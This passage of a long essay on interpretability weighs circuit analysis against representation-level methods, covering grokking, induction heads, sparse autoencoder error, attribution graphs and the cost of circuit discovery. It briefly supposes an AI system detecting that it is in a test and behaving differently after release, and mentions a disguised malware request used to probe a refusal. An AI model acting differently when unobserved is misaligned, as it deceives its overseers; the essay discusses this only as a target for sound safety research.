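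Most circuit research goes in the direction that Anderson recommends. Wang and colleagues already knew that GPT-2 small could complete sentences about Mary and John, and they broke that ability down rather than deducing it from the weights. Anderson's warning applies more directly to the ambition of cataloguing a network's parts and predicting from the catalogue what the network will do in situations that nobody has observed. Some safety researchers hope to do this so that they can find dangerous behaviour before it happens. Anderson also cautioned that, apart from the one-way street between a system and its parts, there may be no useful parallel between simple physical systems and complex biological or cultural ones, so we can't infer from his physics how hard such prediction would be for a language model.

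### Two abilities that appeared during training

Researchers also call an ability emergent when it appears suddenly, either during training or as models get larger. Similarly, Hendrycks and Hiscott describe properties that appear at a certain level of complexity but are absent from a smaller number of identical components. Researchers have explained at least two abilities that emerged suddenly in terms of parts.

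One is modular addition, the clock-like arithmetic from the earlier sections. In 2023, Neel Nanda and others trained a small one-layer transformer on a minority of the possible sums. The network soon got all the training sums right and nearly all the others wrong, as it would if it had memorised the answers. Much later in training, it began to get the others right too. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

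Nanda and others reverse-engineered the network and found the clock method, which scores each candidate answer $c$ by adding up waves of the form $\cos(k(a+b-c))$, one for each of a few values of $k$. With a single wave, the right answer scores only slightly higher than the candidates nearest to it. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2. The table below gives the scores for candidates at each distance from 2, using waves with $k$ = 30° and $k$ = 150°.

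| Distance from the right answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k$ = 30° | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 |
| $k$ = 150° | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −1 |
| Sum | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

Each wave alone puts the right answer only 0.13 ahead of the next-best answer, but the two together put it 1 ahead. Neither wave separates the answers this clearly, so the separation is emergent in the weak sense, and the table shows exactly where it comes from.

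The explanation also accounts for the sudden improvement. Nanda and others used their description of the mechanism to measure how much of it the network had built at each stage of training. The wave method grew gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers. Performance on new sums improved when training, helped by a penalty on large weights, removed those answers. Someone who tracked only the network's accuracy would have seen the ability appear suddenly.

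But to reach this explanation, the researchers had to notice that the network arranges all the numbers on circles. This is a fact about its representations, and they didn't find it by inspecting neurons one at a time. It fits Anderson's point that explaining the whole takes concepts that the parts don't supply.

The other ability depends on induction heads, which also appear in the name circuit. An induction head continues a repeated pattern. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, the head attends to the earlier "B" and makes "B" a more likely next token. It depends on a previous token head in an earlier layer, which copies information about each token onto the token after it. The induction head can then use the later "A" to find the position that follows the earlier "A". Neither head can continue the pattern alone, and models with a single attention layer don't develop induction heads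 of this kind. The ability fits Hendrycks and Hiscott's definition well because it is absent in a smaller model of the same design.

In 2022, Catherine Olsson and others at Anthropic reported that induction heads form during a short period early in training, when models also sharply improve at in-context learning, which here means predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. Removing the heads from small attention-only models reduced this ability. For larger models with MLPs, the evidence was mostly that the two changes happened together, so a common cause remained possible. Induction heads explain pattern-copying well, but the evidence that they explain in-context learning in large models is much weaker.

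Both cases show that some emergent abilities can be explained from their parts. But the abilities are narrow, and the first comes from a tiny network. Nobody has explained honesty in a chat model this way.

Researchers have since studied why training produces these parts. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe theoretical work on how induction heads form and why networks use waves for algebraic tasks. They expect more exchanges in which interpretability researchers find a mechanism and theorists derive it from the training process.

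### Networks that survive losing layers

Zou and colleagues consider evidence from residual networks incompatible with "a purely circuit-based account of cognition". In these networks, each layer adds its output to a running total, as in a transformer. In a 2016 study that they cite, Veit and others removed layers from trained image-recognition networks. Removing one layer from a residual network usually made little difference, and errors grew gradually as they removed more, but removing a layer from a conventional network ruined its performance. Zou and colleagues also cite evidence that language models are similarly robust. Hendrycks and Hiscott call this a strong argument for the top-down approach, since it suggests to them that components in isolation are far less informative than the organisation between them.

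The argument has some force. If a behaviour depended on a chain of components, each passing a result to the next, breaking the chain should end the behaviour. Zou and colleagues think that residual networks instead refine one stable representation over many nearly interchangeable layers. Each layer makes a small improvement, so losing any one matters little.

Veit and others explained the robustness by the network's wiring, however. With two layers $f_1$ and $f_2$, the output for an input $x$ is

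$$x + f_1(x) + f_2\big(x + f_1(x)\big)$$

In a two-layer network with shortcuts, a signal can go through both layers, through either one, or around both, which makes four routes. With $n$ layers there are $2^n$ routes, and removing one layer closes half of them, so a ten-layer network would still have 512 of its 1,024 routes. A network without shortcuts has one route, and removing any layer closes it. Counting routes this way is a simplification, because a nonlinear layer's response to a sum isn't the sum of its responses. Veit and others compared a residual network to an ensemble, a group of smaller networks that vote. This account uses components and their connections to explain the same robustness that Zou and colleagues use to argue against such explanations.

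Circuits can also be redundant. The microprocessor Jonas and Kording studied is a circuit, yet it could lose any one of many transistors without any effect on the games. GPT-2 small also has redundant backup heads, which Wang and colleagues included in the circuit they described.

Self-repair in larger models has a similar character. In a 2023 paper that Zou and colleagues cite, McGrath and others removed single attention layers from a language model as it recalled facts. They measured how much a layer added directly to the right answer's logit and how far the logit fell when they removed the layer. If nothing compensates, the two numbers should match, so the amount of self-repair is

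$$\text{direct contribution} - \text{fall in the logit after removal}$$

Suppose one layer adds 2 points to the right answer's logit, and a later layer responds by subtracting 1. If the later layer stops subtracting when the first is removed, the logit falls by only 1 point, so half of the loss is made up for. McGrath and others found similar compensation. When a layer was removed, a later attention layer took over some of its work, which they named the hydra effect after the monster that grew new heads. They also found that late MLP layers tend to push down the model's favourite answer, and push less when an earlier layer is missing. The hydra effect occurred even though the model was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random components during training and so might be expected to create backups. Most removals affected only a few later layers, so researchers have a fairly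 small set of places to look for the compensation.

These experiments do count against accounts in which a behaviour depends on a small set of components and no others. Circuit researchers had already found such accounts too simple when they discovered the backup heads. Redundancy also causes a more serious practical problem. Removing a component to measure its importance gives an underestimate if other components compensate, and a circuit that looks complete can leave out parts that matter only when others fail. Wang and colleagues' completeness test exposed this weakness in their own circuit. Redundancy makes circuits harder to find and check, but nobody has yet shown that it makes them impossible to find.

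Layer-removal results are also weak evidence about any particular behaviour. A model could keep nearly all of its average accuracy after losing a layer and still lose one ability that barely affects the average. Hendrycks and Hiscott write that models often "largely retain the same overall behaviours", but a safety researcher may care about a rare behaviour.

### Controlling a complex system

Zou and colleagues also argue that changing a complex system's low-level mechanisms often has diffuse and unexpected effects on the rest of the system, and that safety engineers commonly work top-down for this reason. A change to a representation should be easier to predict, because it targets the property researchers want to change.

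One of their experiments gives this some support. They looked for a direction associated with memorised text by comparing famous quotations with imitations written by GPT-4, and then asked a 13-billion-weight LLaMA-2 model to complete over 100 well-known quotations. The model normally reproduced 89.3% of them exactly, but only 47.6% when they subtracted the direction from its activations. A similar direction, found using the opening lines of famous books, lowered the figure to 37.9%. Random vectors had little effect, with the model still reproducing 85.4% and 87.4% in the two cases. To check for damage to the model's general knowledge, they asked it for the years of historical events, and accuracy fell only from 97.2% to 96.2%.

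The intervention greatly reduced one behaviour and left a related one nearly unchanged, and the researchers didn't need to know which components store quotations. But one test can't rule out other side effects, and the experiment didn't compare the intervention with changes to individual mechanisms. It shows that control at the level of representations can be fairly precise, but not that control through individual mechanisms can't be.

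### Choosing a level

The first two of the four steps hold in the weak sense: large networks are complex, and they have properties that no single part has. The third step, that the parts therefore can't explain those properties, fails, though Anderson's warning about reconstructing a whole from its parts still applies. The fourth step, from emergence to representations, needs separate support, because emergence gives researchers a reason to consider levels above the neuron, and representations are only one of them. Others are attention heads, circuits of features, algorithms and outward behaviour.

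Hendrycks and Hiscott take their rule for choosing a level of study from Gell-Mann, whom they quote as advising researchers to "operate at the level of most invariances" and look for general rules there. A level has many invariances when its regularities stay the same as details change. Gell-Mann also wanted scientists to connect the levels. In a Web of Stories interview about his book *The Quark and the Jaguar*, he said that people need to build staircases from the bottom up and the top down, and also study each subject at its own level. In a passage that Murphy (2019) quotes, he applies this to psychology and biology and recommends working from both ends. Zou and colleagues also use the staircase image when they call for both kinds of research. Hendrycks and Hiscott are harsher on mechanistic work and want to reduce its resources, citing its track record as well as emergence.

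Researchers can test which level has the most invariances. Simon and colleagues review studies that found similar representations in networks with different random starting weights, widths and architectures. Some found similarities between networks trained on images and on text, and these tended to grow with model size and performance. This supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument. But other studies in the same review found similarities between individual neurons, and a 2026 study by Gröger and others showed that the apparent convergence of representations depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity. Modular addition is also hard to fit into a simple ranking of levels. Different small networks learned different methods, called clock and pizza, but a more abstract algorithm seems to cover both. In that case the most stable description of the network is a procedure, and researchers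 found it by studying neurons.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) replies more directly to Hendrycks and Hiscott. A mechanistic explanation in the classic sense already covers the *organisation* that they say isolated components lack. Mechanisms also nest inside one another. A neuron's firing is a single activity in an account of a brain circuit, and it has its own mechanism involving ion channels. No level is uniquely mechanistic, so interpretability researchers can dismiss the charge of reductionism. This answers the charge well, but if representations can be parts of a high-level mechanism, then representation engineering and circuit research differ only in the level they study, and the dispute about which level is more useful remains.

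Simon and colleagues answer the related objection that microscopic theories are too zoomed in to capture the high-level behaviour that matters. They compare theories of training to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. They think all three will probably be necessary, with mechanistic interpretability, which studies circuits, as the middle level connecting the other two.

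They also give an example in which building up from basic rules has worked. Theorists studied how a network's training behaves as its width grows towards infinity, much as Anderson's physicists studied infinitely large systems. The results indicate how settings such as the learning rate (the size of each training update) should change with width, so engineers can tune a small model and scale its settings for a much larger one. The theory doesn't yet fully explain why this works so well at practical sizes. It also predicts how to train a model, but not what the model will say. Simon and colleagues expect such theories to remain too low-level, on their own, to answer questions about meaning.

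## The argument from compression and the unexplained remainder

An explanation built up from a network's parts might exist and still be too long for anyone to use. In their AI Frontiers essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest that all their theoretical objections to mechanistic work might come down to this problem. Researchers want a detailed account of a huge model that is also short enough to understand and, ideally, to remember. The weights of today's advanced models take up terabytes, and a terabyte is a billion kilobytes. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could distil such a model's behaviour into less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph.

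They also argue that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, someone could probably build a far smaller model to do the same job, and nobody would have needed the large one. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved "ages ago".

Hendrycks and Hiscott accept that researchers can compress a model a great deal by identifying its core features, but they expect this to lose the edge cases, the many unusual inputs for which no simple rule gives the right answer. They think much of a model's complexity exists to deal with these cases, and safety risks often arise there. One of their examples comes from a 2021 study of BERT, an older language model. Researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a single neuron, but on another dataset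 the same neuron responded most strongly to quite different sentences.

However, the size of the weights is a poor guide to how long an explanation has to be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat explanation as a special kind of compression. An equation and a starting position can replace an endless list of a pendulum's positions because the motion is regular, but nobody can shorten a list of random numbers. A network that does well on new inputs must have picked up regularities from its training data, so there should be something to compress. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that not every compression explains anything, since a zip file is no easier to understand than the original.

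They also admit that a readable result isn't guaranteed. They conjecture that people can understand the algorithms learned by networks that generalise, and they think mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless this is true. Even if it is, a network may learn an enormous number of regularities. No short rule gives the capital of every country, and a language model stores many facts of this kind.

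### Computational irreducibility

*The limited upside of interpretability*, a 2022 forum post, makes an older version of the argument. A system is computationally irreducible if no simplified model can predict its future without working through the steps in between. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in millions of years without simulating the journey, but ecologists usually have no such shortcut for an ecosystem. The post suggests that an advanced AI agent interacting with its environment will plausibly be more like the ecosystem. If so, the most efficient way to predict its behaviour would be to run it in that exact environment, and tracing its circuits might take an unrealistic amount of time and computation.

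The post cites the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate the brain, as a cautionary tale and says the project failed because of irreducibility. The neuroscientists it quotes objected that a large simulation was premature and that the project had sidelined researchers who study thought and behaviour. Those are reasons to doubt the plan, but they don't show that the brain is irreducible, and nobody has shown that language models are.

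Irreducibility would also limit exact predictions more than rough ones. A commenter on the post gives the example of AlphaZero, a chess program. Nobody can predict its moves without running it, but someone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. Similarly, researchers might find a computation that checks whether an AI system is still in a test environment, and learn from it that the system could behave differently after release. According to the post, rough models can make reliable predictions, but these will probably be limited in scope. A few such predictions could still be very useful for safety. Researchers can also run a language model on any input, so their main difficulty is knowing which inputs to try.

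### Explanations that nobody has to read in full

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, describes a related worry that faithful explanations grow more complex along with the systems they describe until they are useless. He replies that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and biologists haven't given up. This only partly answers the worry, because a deterministic system can still need a very long explanation. A better reply is that a biologist can look up one enzyme without reading the rest of what is known in biology, which is far more than one person could read.

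An explanation of a network could likewise be long if it is modular and searchable. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) say in *Circuit Tracing* that the basic reason for wanting features that make sense individually is that nobody then has to think about all of them at once. This reply works only if the parts are fairly independent. GPT-2 small, for example, has backup heads that take over when other heads fail, and a separate entry for each head can miss this interaction.

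Researchers can also explain one behaviour at a time. The name circuit's procedure can be described in a sentence, but that doesn't imply that all of GPT-2 small can be. The efficiency argument therefore has little force against explanations of single behaviours. The objection about edge cases still applies, since a dangerous behaviour may be one that nobody thought to study.

Machines could also read the explanations, a possibility that Ameisen and colleagues raise themselves. Researchers already use language models to label features, but somebody then has to check the labels. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) discusses work on automated scoring in which one feature responded at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covered every use of "stop" still got a high score. Gao and colleagues warn that such mistakes become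 more serious as features become more specific.

### Measuring the remainder

Each of these replies allows an explanation to leave something out, so it matters how much is missing. One measure looks at the activations. If $h$ is an activation, $\hat h$ is its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, and $\bar h$ is the average activation, then

$$\text{fraction of variance unexplained} = \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

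A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and always guessing the average scores 1. The drawback is that a small error in an important direction can affect the output more than a large error in an unimportant one.

Another measure therefore looks at the network's performance. Researchers insert the reconstruction in place of the real activation, let the later layers run as usual, and record the loss. For a language model, the loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. They compare this with the loss when they set the activation to zero. The fraction of loss recovered is

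$$\frac{\text{loss with zeros} - \text{loss with reconstruction}}{\text{loss with zeros} - \text{normal loss}}$$

Suppose an invented model has a normal loss of 2.0. The loss rises to 10.0 with zeros and to 2.4 with the reconstruction. The fraction recovered is then

$$\frac{10.0 - 2.4}{10.0 - 2.0} = \frac{7.6}{8.0} = 95\%$$

The explanation looks nearly complete largely because the score uses a loss of 10.0 as its baseline. Setting the residual stream to zero erases everything the network has computed up to that layer. The resulting loss is about as bad as guessing at random among 22,000 tokens, so even a poor reconstruction would be a big improvement. If the researchers had instead replaced each activation with the average one, and the loss had been 4.0, the same reconstruction would have recovered only 80%.

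Gao and colleagues propose a more demanding comparison, based on how much computation it would take to train an ordinary model to the same loss. Large increases in training computation usually lower the loss only slightly. If ten times as much computation lowers the invented model's loss by 0.2, then the model with the reconstruction, whose loss is 0.4 higher than normal, performs like a model trained with a hundredth of the computation. Researchers could therefore recover 95% of the loss and still be missing most of the benefit of the extra training computation.

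### What sparse autoencoders leave out

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on the activations of GPT-4. By the zero comparison, it recovered 98.2% of the loss. But with the reconstruction inserted, GPT-4 did only as well as a model trained with 10% as much computation. The reconstruction replaced the activations at just one layer, five-sixths of the way through the network. The autoencoder did not explain the other layers, which ran normally.

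A larger autoencoder would help, but perhaps only up to a point. Gao and colleagues found that their errors fitted a curve much better if it included a constant term that no increase in size removes:

$$\text{error} = \alpha n^{\beta} + e$$

Here $n$ is the number of features, $\beta$ is negative, and $e$ is the error that remains however large $n$ becomes. This error depends on how many features the autoencoder may use at once. Using the values from Gao and colleagues' fit for GPT-4, $e$ is about 20% of the variance for 32 active features and about 18% for 128. These figures extrapolate to an autoencoder of infinite size, so they are only a rough guide. Gao and colleagues suggest that the activations may contain other kinds of structure, or unstructured noise.

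Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this remainder in open models from Google and Meta with 2 to 9 billion weights. They split each error into a linear part, which a single fixed linear map can predict from the original activation, and a nonlinear part, which is the rest. They put the linear part at about half of the error, though it ranged from 15% to 72% between autoencoders. A linear map also accounted for 70% to 95% of the variation in the *size* of the error.

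The linear part shrank as the autoencoders grew, presumably because larger ones learned features that smaller ones had missed. In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied most closely, the nonlinear part stayed about the same across a wide range of sizes when the number of active features was fixed. It fell when the autoencoders could use more features at once, but that makes the explanation of each activation longer. At other layers it also fell somewhat with size, so this floor may not exist at every layer.

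The nonlinear part seems to matter to the model's performance. When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the reconstruction, the model's loss improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part. They also trained a new autoencoder on each part. The one for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were about 5 points less interpretable on an automated test. Both gaps are modest but consistent with the nonlinear part containing fewer unlearned features. A better method of choosing active features reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

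Larger autoencoders also tended to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones. This gives some support to the worry about edge cases, since the remainder isn't spread evenly and scaling up doesn't quickly fix the worst examples. But Engels and colleagues didn't test whether these tokens are the ones that matter for unusual or dangerous behaviour.

Low error doesn't guarantee a good explanation either. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large autoencoder could give every possible activation its own feature, which would reconstruct everything perfectly but explain nothing. A feature's description can also miss part of what the feature does. When they replaced feature values in GPT-2 small with values predicted from simple text patterns, the predictions captured more of the model's performance than a table of which word tends to follow which. That was progress in 2024, but such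 a table is a weak baseline.

### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic tried to extend this approach to the whole network with attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the steps a model takes to produce one token of its answer to one prompt. They published the method in March 2025 and applied it to a small 18-layer model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

They begin by training a cross-layer transcoder. A sparse autoencoder reproduces an activation, but a transcoder imitates the computation of an MLP, taking in what the MLP takes in and predicting what it puts out. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If $a^{\ell'}$ is the list of feature activations at layer $\ell'$, the prediction for layer $\ell$ is

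$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where the tables of weights $W$ determine what each feature adds to each layer. Replacing every MLP with these predictions gives a "replacement model". The best one for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The team had excluded prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence, so the test left out the easiest cases.

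Because a model that agrees half the time isn't much use for explaining a particular answer, the team corrects it separately for each prompt. They add back the difference between each real MLP output and its prediction, and freeze the attention percentages and rescaling factors at their real values. The corrected model reproduces the original's answer exactly. With those quantities frozen, the input to each feature is a simple sum, and the contribution of feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is

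$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active $s$ is and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. The graph has nodes for the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the possible outputs, and the corrections. The team calls the corrections error nodes. An error node feeds into other nodes but has no inputs of its own, so any path that leads back to one stops there.

Ameisen and colleagues demonstrate the method by asking a model for the acronym of a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", with the opening N already supplied. The model answers "DAG". In the graph, features for each of the last three words feed into features that promote the matching initial, and these feed into a feature that promotes "DAG". When the team reversed the activity of the features for each word, the related initials weakened, as expected from the graph.

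Suppose a feature in such a graph gets 1.5 units of input from features for "Digital", 1.5 from features for "Analytics", and 1.0 from error nodes. A quarter of its input is unexplained. The team's completeness score averages the explained share over all nodes, weighting important ones more heavily. Their replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence that runs from the prompt to the answer without passing through an error node. The explained shares multiply along a path, so if each step is 80% explained, 64% of the influence remains after two steps and 51% after three. On one example prompt, the graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With an ordinary transcoder for each layer, whose features form longer chains, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37.

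A full graph can have millions of connections, so the team prunes it to the most influential parts. For another acronym prompt, they report how much completeness this costs:

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (the default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

This example illustrates the compression argument. A person can take in the 27-node graph fairly easily, but it accounts for little more than half of the input its nodes receive, and it covers only one token of one answer. The paper's simplified diagrams are even smaller, and the team deliberately did not measure how much of the behaviour those diagrams account for.

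The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model left about 11.5% of the MLP outputs unexplained, with an average of 88 features active per token. Haiku's left 21.7% unexplained, with 235 features active, even though it had three times as many features in total. In some cases, everything of interest falls in the unexplained part. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, which the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the team couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. They find this unsurprising because the text was so unlike the transcoder's training data, but attempts to get around a model's safeguards are often unusual in this way.

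Error nodes also don't capture everything that is missing. Because the method freezes the attention percentages, a graph can't explain why a model attended to one place instead of another. When Haiku chose the right year for the end of the Second World War from three options, the graph showed that it answered "B" because of a feature marking B as correct, but not how the model identified B as correct. The corrected model may also get its answer by different steps from the original. To check this, the team made the same changes in both models. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew substantially over further layers.

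In a companion paper, the Anthropic team estimates that its graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts it tried. The team built the method and chose the prompts, and the estimate is its own judgement rather than a measured score. Even so, a quarter is much better than nothing for a commercial model. Anthropic has since released open-source tools for making the graphs. A joint report on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, presents replications and extensions by researchers from several organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI.

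### Sparse weights and parameter decomposition

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders both approximate a trained network, and the remainder is the part they fail to capture. Weight-sparse training avoids the need for an approximation by forcing most of a network's weights to be zero during training. Each neuron then connects to only a few others, so a circuit can be small enough to read directly. Barez and colleagues class this as interpretability by design. In 2025, Leo Gao and others at OpenAI trained small language models this way and found that sparser weights made the circuits easier to understand but the models less capable. They also found that this trade-off improved as the models grew.

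Researchers can read a weight-sparse network's connections directly, so they have no transcoder errors to worry about. They still have an unexplained remainder if they cut the network down to the part that performs one task, because the rest may affect the answer. A larger problem for safety is that people mostly use dense models, and an explanation of a sparse model is evidence about a dense one only if the two work in the same way. Sparse models are also less capable, which fits the compression argument because it suggests that some of the dense models' complexity was useful.

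Parameter decomposition starts from an ordinary network but divides up its weights instead of its activations. Dan Braun, Lee Sharkey and others proposed a version in early 2025 and tested it on toy networks. The aim is to write the weights as a sum of simple components, only a few of which the network needs for any given input. Take this small table of weights:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

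For the input (1, 1), the full table gives (4, 4). The left-hand component gives (4, 4) and the right-hand component gives (0, 0). For the input (1, −1), the full table gives (2, −2), all from the right-hand component. If the network only ever receives inputs like these, it has two separate mechanisms, but looking at single weights would not reveal them because all four weights take part in both.

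The components add up exactly to the original weights, so they leave no remainder in the weights. A remainder appears when researchers claim that an input needs only some of the components. For the input (1, 0), the full table gives (3, 1) but the left-hand component alone gives (2, 2), so a short explanation that mentions only that component is wrong by (1, −1). The remainder is therefore best measured by how much the output changes when researchers switch off the components they consider irrelevant.

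### The same test applied to concept vectors

Hendrycks and Hiscott use the compression argument against bottom-up research, but a concept vector compresses far more drastically than an attribution graph. It is one direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. If $v$ is a concept vector of length 1, the share of an activation's variance that it describes is

$$\frac{\text{variance of } v^\top h}{\text{total variance of } h}$$

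If variation were spread evenly across a space of 4,096 dimensions, one direction would describe 1/4,096 of it, or about 0.02%. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so a single direction could describe considerably more than that, but it would normally still leave nearly all of the activation undescribed. A model that kept only the honesty direction at some layer would lose all information about the question it was answering.

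This isn't a fair test of what Zou and colleagues claim, since they never said that the honesty vector describes the whole activation. A fairer test would ask how much of the difference between honest and dishonest behaviour the vector accounts for. Researchers could run a model once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to lie, and then transfer only the part of the activation that lies along the vector from the honest run to the dishonest one. If $M$ is how often the model answers truthfully, the share of the behaviour that the vector accounts for is

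$$\frac{M(\text{dishonest run with transfer}) - M(\text{dishonest run})}{M(\text{honest run}) - M(\text{dishonest run})}$$

This has the same form as the fraction of loss recovered. If the model told the truth 90% of the time in the honest runs, 20% in the dishonest runs and 55% after the transfer, the vector would account for half of the difference. The other half would depend on something else in the activations, which the vector would not identify.

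Zou and colleagues' experiment on memorised quotations gives a rough idea of such a remainder, because more than half of the model's exact completions remained after they subtracted the memorisation direction. Weak subtraction may explain some of these, but the model may also store quotations in ways the direction misses. An attribution graph has error nodes that mark what it leaves unexplained, but a concept vector has no equivalent, so researchers find out what it misses only if they test for it.

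## What each approach costs as models grow

A concept vector explains much less of a network's activity than an attribution graph does, but takes much less work to produce. Producing either one takes computation (mostly runs of the network), researchers' time, and prior knowledge. These requirements grow in different ways as models get larger and as researchers study more behaviours or concepts.

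### Counting runs

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers, so a researcher who treats each head and each MLP layer as one component has 156 to test. Suppose they have 100 pairs of prompts for one task, such as sentences about Mary and John with matching sentences about three unrelated people. Patching one component takes one run per pair, so patching all of them takes

$$156 \times 100 = 15{,}600$$

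runs, plus 200 to record the ordinary activations for both prompts in each pair.

Because of backup heads, the researcher might also want to patch components two at a time. Patching all $156 \times 155 / 2 = 12{,}090$ pairs would take 1,209,000 runs. Testing every larger group is impractical, since even the 26 heads of the name circuit form about 67 million subsets.

Researchers can avoid most of these runs by estimating the effect of each patch. If $h$ is a component's normal activation, $h'$ is its activation on the other prompt, and $g$ is the gradient (how sensitive the measure of success is to each number in $h$), the estimated change is

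$$(h' - h)^\top g$$

For example, if a single number falls from 3 to 1 and the gradient is 0.5, the estimated change is −1. One backward pass gives the gradients for every component, so each prompt pair needs two forward passes and one backward pass. A set of 100 pairs needs 300 passes, however many components there are.

Reading a concept the way Zou and colleagues read honesty takes 200 runs for 100 contrast pairs, and reading 1,000 concepts takes 200,000 runs. Each run produces the activations at every layer, so reading more layers doesn't require more runs.

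The table compares these counts with those for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-weight language model from 2022 that has 80 layers with 64 heads each.

| Experiment, with 100 prompt pairs | GPT-2 small (156 components) | Chinchilla (5,200 components) |
|---|---|---|
| Patch each component | 15,600 | 520,000 |
| Patch every pair of components | 1,209,000 | About 1.35 billion |
| Estimate every component's effect from gradients | 300 | 300 |
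| Read one concept | 200 | 200 |
| Read 1,000 concepts | 200,000 | 200,000 |

Chinchilla has about 600 times as many weights as GPT-2 small, so each run takes roughly 600 times as much computation. Patching every component also takes 33 times as many runs, so its total computation grows about 20,000-fold. The computation needed to read a concept, or to estimate the effects of patching from gradients, grows only 600-fold. Top-down work therefore takes far less computation than exhaustive patching, but not far less than gradient estimation. Estimating the components' effects for 1,000 behaviours would take 300,000 passes, compared with 200,000 runs to read 1,000 concepts.

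### Automated circuit discovery

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues describe the usual search for a circuit as three steps. Researchers choose a behaviour with a dataset and a measure of success, decide how finely to divide the network, and then run patching experiments to remove the parts that don't matter to the behaviour. Their algorithm, ACDC, automates the third step.

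ACDC starts at the output and works backwards through the network's connections. At each one, it replaces the information that passes along the connection with the value from another prompt. Let $D(H)$ measure how far the next-token probabilities of the cut-down network $H$ are from those of the full network. ACDC deletes the connection for good if

$$D(H \text{ without the connection}) - D(H) < \tau$$

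where $\tau$ is a threshold that the researcher sets. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

The team tried this on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. But with some settings it failed on other tasks. It tended to miss the negative heads in the name circuit, and in one experiment the result depended on the order in which it tested connections. Redundancy could make the order matter. If two routes carry the same information, deleting either does little harm, so ACDC deletes the one it tests first and then keeps the other.

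ACDC tests each connection at most once, so with 100 prompt pairs it could need 3.2 million runs on GPT-2 small. The number of connections grows with roughly the square of the number of components, and Chinchilla would have about 35 million. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) write in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that the number of runs grows exponentially, but this doesn't follow from the algorithm.

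Syed and colleagues replaced the individual tests with the gradient estimate and kept the connections with the highest scores. On two of three tasks, the resulting circuits were closer than ACDC's to the ones people had found. On the one task where the team compared the estimates with real patching, they accounted for only 27% of the variation in the measured effects, and the team concluded that they overstated the effects about twofold. Rough scores can still be good enough to separate important connections from unimportant ones. Syed and colleagues recommend using the estimate first to discard most of the network, then running ACDC on what remains.

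Neither method explains the circuit it finds. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) calls this the major downside of automated methods. The version of the name circuit that researchers found by hand has 1,041 connections by Conmy and colleagues' count, so a researcher who got it from an algorithm would still have to do most of the interpretation.

### What a 70-billion-weight model took

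The best-known test of circuit analysis on a large model is *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), which examines how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. A much smaller model wouldn't have worked, because the 7-billion-weight version chose the right letter only 26% of the time, about as often as guessing, while the full model scored 68%. The paper studies how Chinchilla gets from the right answer's text to its letter, and leaves aside how it knows which answer is right.

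The computation was manageable because the team could read every component's direct effect from the sum in the residual stream, without a separate run for each. 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the total positive direct effect. The team then patched these components one at a time. Patching all 45 together recovered most of the model's performance on the chosen topics.

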